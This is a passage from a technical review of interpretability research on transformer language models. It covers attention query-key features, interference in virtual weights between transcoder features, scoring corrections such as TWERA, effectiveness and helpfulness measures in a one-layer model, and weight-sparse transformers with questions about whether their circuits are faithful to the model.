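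In another example, they asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow and found a mechanism they had not expected. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they did not. They found no clear evidence that Haiku first worked out the banana's colour and then compared it with the colour in the question. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raised the attention scores of the first group of heads and lowered those of the second, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

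The attention weight also depends on the terms for competing positions. The researchers can compute these too, but they have to look for the important ones by hand. In models with rotary position embedding, the scores also depend on position information that is not in the stream features. Error terms still prevent some explanations. In the multiple-choice example, features for "correct answer" drew attention to the right option, but the researchers could not fully trace how the model had computed those features.

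### Simplifying the attention side

Individual heads may not be the best units for explaining attention either. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that could each use a weighted mixture of a layer's attention patterns. Restricting every feature to one head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same error. They also describe an unfinished method that learns separate query and key features and matches each query feature with only one key feature, which avoids the large number of feature pairs.

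Additional training can also make a model use fewer attention connections. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examines such a model. In a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five late-layer query–key pairs carried 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the answer "small". Features for "opposite" and "large" mainly affected the keys. The paper describes this as consistent with the results of Kamath and colleagues, although in their French version of the task an important "opposite" signal was on the query side.

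*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for a few meaningful subspaces inside a head instead of using a large dictionary of features. In one example, it splits a head's scores into a part based on the order of items, a part based on the words themselves and an unexplained remainder. When the subspaces for the first two parts overlap, the method counts whatever they have in common toward the part it removes first, so the size of each part depends on which one that is.

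## Reading feature weights without a prompt, and interference

An attribution graph explains a model's behaviour on one prompt, and the next prompt needs a new graph. Researchers would prefer to read a model as one reads a computer program, with one description of each connection that holds in every context. Virtual weights between features look suitable for this, because an analyst can compute them from the trained weights alone. For the cross-layer transcoders of the previous section, the virtual weight from feature s to a later feature t is

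V_st = e_t · Σ_l d_s^l,

where e_t is the direction that t reads, d_s^l is the direction that s writes at layer l, and the sum runs over the layers where s writes before t reads. On a particular prompt, a_s V_st is the part of the edge that travels straight along the residual stream. V_st leaves out routes through attention heads, whose strength changes with the text.

Feature weights are hard to read without a prompt because a model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. Nearly every pair of features therefore has a non-zero virtual weight, even pairs with no useful connection. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding these *interference weights* was the main reason their team at Anthropic studied attribution graphs. They suspect that these weights may be the fundamental bottleneck for any analysis that goes beyond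 single prompts.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model passes three features through a stream with only two dimensions. It can space their directions evenly, at 120 degrees to one another:

u_1 = (1, 0), u_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), u_3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

If a later layer reads each feature along its own direction, the virtual weights are the dot products of these vectors. Each feature has a weight of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. Ideally the −0.5s would be zeros, but no choice of directions can achieve this, because a table of dot products of two-dimensional vectors has rank at most 2, and a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 3.

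The effect of the −0.5s depends on which features are active together. If only feature 1 is active, with an activation of 1, the later layer reads 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, which gives the correct result. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the layer reads 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features arrive at half strength. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to remove interference between features that rarely occur together.

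For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the average squared product between different vectors is at least (n − d) / (d(n − 1)). This gives 0.25 for the three vectors above, which is 0.5 squared. For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the root-mean-square product is at least 0.06, about the same as for random directions. However, 4,096 features form more than 8 million pairs. If the directions were random, the largest product among those pairs would be about 0.3, so a large virtual weight can arise by chance.

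The problem gets worse when a layer computes something new from superposed features. In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Olah pointed out that the weights between such features are then in superposition as well. To connect feature 1 to feature 2 with a weight of 1, the layer can use the matrix u_2 u_1^T. With the three vectors above, this one intended connection produces eight others:

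| Source | To feature 1 | To feature 2 | To feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Feature 3 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Interference can also help. If the layer needs a connection from feature 2 to feature 1 as well, each intended connection adds 0.25 to the other.

Olah and his co-authors now doubt that a model's weights are always a sum of intended connections that an analyst could separate again. Suppose two features share one dimension, represented as +1 and −1, and the model must double both. Adding the intended connections gives a weight of 2 · 1 · 1 + 2 · (−1) · (−1) = 4, but a weight of 2 doubles each feature.

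### Large weights between features that never meet

Ameisen and colleagues looked for interference in their 18-layer research model. For 1,000 features, they checked across about 150 million tokens whether the features at the two ends of each connection were ever active together. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They call this suggestive rather than conclusive, because those features might be active together in rarer texts.

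Small trained models give clearer evidence because the experimenter knows what they are supposed to compute. Olah and colleagues trained models to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them. In two models trained from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In this task, the useful weights were also mostly larger than the interference weights. In a harder task, where models had to learn random connections between 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

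The note gives two definitions of interference. One compares each virtual weight with the value it would have if the model could set every connection independently. The other measures how the loss changes when the virtual weight is removed. Both require too much computation for a large model, because the 30 million features of Haiku's largest transcoder form hundreds of trillions of pairs.

### Weighting a connection by joint activity

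A cheaper correction multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two ends are active together. Ameisen and colleagues describe two versions. *Expected residual attribution* (ERA) is the average contribution of the source to the target, counting only tokens where the target is active:

ERA_st = E[a_s · 1(a_t > 0)] · V_st.

Here E is the average over all tokens, and 1(a_t > 0) is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations of a feature often have little to do with its main meaning, so *target-weighted* ERA, or TWERA, gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

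TWERA_st = (E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]) · V_st.

Suppose a target feature has an activation of 4 on 10 out of 1,000 tokens. Four possible sources show what the two scores do:

| Source | Virtual weight | Source's activation on those 10 tokens | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2 on eight of them | 0.0048 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 50 on all ten | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| D | −0.9 | none, because D silences the target | 0 | 0 |

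Both scores correctly discard B, which has a large weight but never affects the target. They also discard D, although D may be why the target is inactive elsewhere. They rank C slightly above A, although C's virtual weight is 30 times smaller. Ameisen and colleagues also found in practice that many tiny virtual weights received high TWERA scores. Such a ranking reflects the statistics of the text as much as the model's weights. Both scores also leave out routes through attention heads.

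Even so, TWERA made some features easier to understand. A feature that leads the model to name a game had many large virtual weights with unrelated features. Sorting by TWERA removed many of these and kept sensible connections, such as one with an "Ultimate frisbee" feature.

Restricting the analysis to a narrow subject also helps. Ameisen and colleagues selected the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems that add two numbers below 100. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, and most of the virtual weights between them made arithmetical sense. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 feed features for sums that end in 5.

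Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested a similar correction on image models. They multiplied each virtual weight by the share of inputs on which both features were active. For each of 50 kinds of object, they then replaced the ten most strongly connected earlier features with their averages and measured how often the model still recognised the object:

| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
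|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by virtual weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by joint activity | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by both combined | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined score found more important features than either of its parts in all three models. However, the experiment tests features rather than connections, because replacing a feature removes all its effects, including those along other routes.

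### A one-layer model written out in full

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference directly in a language model small enough to allow it. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation and no biases, so every virtual weight is an exact, fixed product. The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP layer, then multiplied out every connection between tokens, features and logits:

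| Connection | Product | Millions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | W_U W_E | 21.0 |
| Tokens → features | W_enc W_E | 21.0 |
| Features → logits | W_U W_dec | 16.8 |
| Tokens → heads → logits | W_U W_OV W_E | 83.9 |
| Tokens → heads → features | W_enc W_OV W_E | 83.9 |
| Attention scores | W_E^T W_QK W_E | 104.9 |

W_enc and W_dec hold the directions that the transcoder's features read from and write to. W_E has 5,120 columns, one for each token and one for each of 1,024 positions, and each of the four heads has its own tables. The expansion turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The expanded version gives exactly the same output as the original if it includes an error term for what the transcoder misses.

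Turner and his co-authors then asked how much each weight changes the model's output, and whether the change is an improvement. They call the size of the change the weight's *effectiveness*. It estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that acts on a single logit, the formula is

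effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² p(1 − p)],

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. The size of the weight is only one factor. If w = 2 and s = 1, the effectiveness is 0.32 for a token with a probability of 20%, but only 0.0002 for a token with a probability of 0.01%.

A weight's *helpfulness* is the average increase in loss when the researchers remove it, so a negative value means that the weight is harmful. For a weight on a single logit, it is

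helpfulness = E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(target token is correct)].

In the example with a probability of 20%, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.81 when the target token is correct and lowers it by 0.19 when it is not. The weight therefore helps if the token is correct more than about 9.5% of the time. Most weights similarly help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the researchers needed up to a billion tokens to determine the sign of the average change in loss.

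### "IN" and "utions"

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes correctly by predicting "E" after "IN". The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention heads to "ely" and the MLP layer to "ATION", but "E" scores fairly well in all three, so it has the highest total.

The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The second term in the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero and the first is always negative, so removing the weight can only lower the loss, which makes it an interference weight. It raises the loss only slightly, because other paths push the probability of "utions" close to zero. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

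Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the top entries are all capitalised endings that could plausibly follow "IN". The example is unusually clear because tokens and logits already have known meanings, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the odd connection.

Large weights sometimes match what a feature responds to. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights are, correctly, for pieces of Chinese characters. Another responds mainly to the ends of French words, but its largest weights are for Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, although some harmful weights remain near the top among the helpful ones.

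Effectiveness can help to uncover a mechanism, as it does for a feature that detects line breaks in lists of program declarations. The feature's largest positive inputs from the tokens → features table come from positions in the text, which would be a strange way to detect a line break. Position information arriving through the attention heads nearly cancels these inputs. The weight from the line-break token itself is positive but small, while other kinds of white space have large negative weights.

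The most effective weights came from white space and line breaks, and they led the researchers to the explanation. When the surrounding text is code, the attention heads supply similar input at line breaks and at other white space. Because of the negative weights, other white space needs much more of this input to activate the feature. TWERA could miss these weights because they keep the feature inactive. Turner and colleagues measure a weight into a feature by whether removing it would switch the feature on or off, so their measure includes such cases.

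### How many of the weights matter

Turner and his co-authors measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six tables to see how it relates to effectiveness across the whole model. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each table, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

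They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The original loss on new text was 3.38.

| Share of weights kept | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did more damage at every level. But even 15% of the virtual weights is about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original model's parameter count, hurt performance badly.

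To see whether another filter could do better, Turner and his co-authors estimated how many weights are worth keeping. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Many of the positive values were too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of percent of the sampled weights had statistically significant positive helpfulness. Since helpfulness measures a weight's value directly, and filtering by effectiveness can already reduce the model to a similar share of its weights, they doubt that any other score for single weights would do much better.

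They instead blame the basis, meaning the choice of tokens and features as the units to connect. Suppose 100 tokens end words, 100 others begin them, and each ending makes every beginning more likely. Connecting the tokens directly takes 10,000 weights, all of them helpful, so filtering any of them out would do harm. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the same rule takes 100 + 1 + 100 = 201 weights. The transcoder features and attention heads could also be improved as units, since some of the features, and probably the heads, still have several unrelated roles.

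The argument is strongest if every helpful weight must be kept, however slight its effect. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. The smaller share is about 8 million weights, less than three times the size of the original model, so a filter that could find them might still be useful. But finding them would require computing the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even in this model. The estimate also assumes that the effect of removing many weights at once equals the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

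### Keeping only the outliers

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach in ordinary language models. Its method, WeightLens, assumes that a virtual weight is meaningful only if it is far larger than the others in its list. For each transcoder feature, it computes the virtual weights from all vocabulary tokens and keeps those at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model. It does the same for the weights from earlier features, with a threshold of 3 standard deviations, and reuses the tokens that describe the features it keeps.

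This assumption is risky because the largest weight in a list can be useless, as the weight from "IN" to "utions" shows. Chance alone also produces outliers. If the weights followed a normal distribution, one or two of GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens would exceed the average by more than 4 standard deviations, and about 22 of 16,000 earlier features would exceed it by more than 3.

WeightLens therefore runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature, which excludes chance connections on the input side. Golimblevskaia and colleagues could not check the tokens that a feature seems to promote in the output, so they treat that part of the description as optional.

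The method gave checked descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2 2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2 1B. These descriptions were about as good as, or better than, those a language model writes from the texts that activate a feature. They scored higher for clarity but lower for purity, which measures whether a feature responds only to what its description covers. Many features evidently also respond to context, which a list of tokens cannot describe.

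Golimblevskaia and colleagues also compared strong virtual weights with attribution graphs for relevant prompts. Many connections appeared in both, but some strong weights played no part in other contexts.

### Training models with few weights

Another solution is to train a model that has few connections to begin with. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models that predict Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

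This makes most virtual weights exactly zero. Suppose every neuron writes to 4 of the stream's 2,000 coordinates and reads from 4. Two randomly chosen neurons then share a coordinate less than 1% of the time, and otherwise have no direct connection. Rotating the stream would destroy the zeros, so individual coordinates can also acquire meanings, which they lack in an ordinary Transformer.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and other units that could keep the loss below a target while every other unit was fixed at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit's units from the full model severely harmed the model's performance on that circuit's task.

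One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The whole circuit has nine connections. Its main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers hope that one could find such a circuit without starting from a task.

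Another circuit detects whether a list is inside another list by using an attention head to average an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A longer list should therefore dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model did make these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

The approach takes a lot of computing power. Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They have begun to train sparse models that imitate an existing model layer by layer, but describe the results as preliminary.

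### Small circuits can be wrong

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. But the search could also find circuits for tasks the model does not do. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that achieved more than 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 units for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

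Even on real tasks, the circuits sometimes worked differently from the model. In one case, a head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit. The circuit still worked because the value vectors it kept were large only at names. Some units also changed meaning once the rest of the network was removed.

Another test used sentences with two names, where the model has to choose the pronoun that matches the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, which makes that method give the wrong answer, the full model was right 81% of the time. Many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that were almost always wrong on these sentences.

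Drori blames the search for small circuits, not the training of sparse models. An important difference from the original experiments is that Drori replaced the removed units with zeros rather than averages. This gave smaller circuits but, as Drori acknowledges, may have made them less faithful. The results therefore cast more doubt on circuit size as a measure of understanding than on the particular circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand.

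Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search by removing one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model. A language model examines the positions where the predictions change most and writes short programs meant to select the positions where the weight matters. To test a program, they restore the weight only at the positions it selects, and separately only at the others. The program passes if it selects no more than half of all positions, the first restoration recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and the second recovers at most 25%.

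They repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Share of non-zero weights explained |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training data. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers in general, and each of its nine input weights has its own description, such as one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

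The descriptions specify when a weight matters but not what it computes. The programs also test little more than the nearest few tokens, so they would miss a weight whose role depends on the structure of a whole sentence. Most non-zero weights remain unexplained even in the sparse models, though some may have roles that such programs cannot express.
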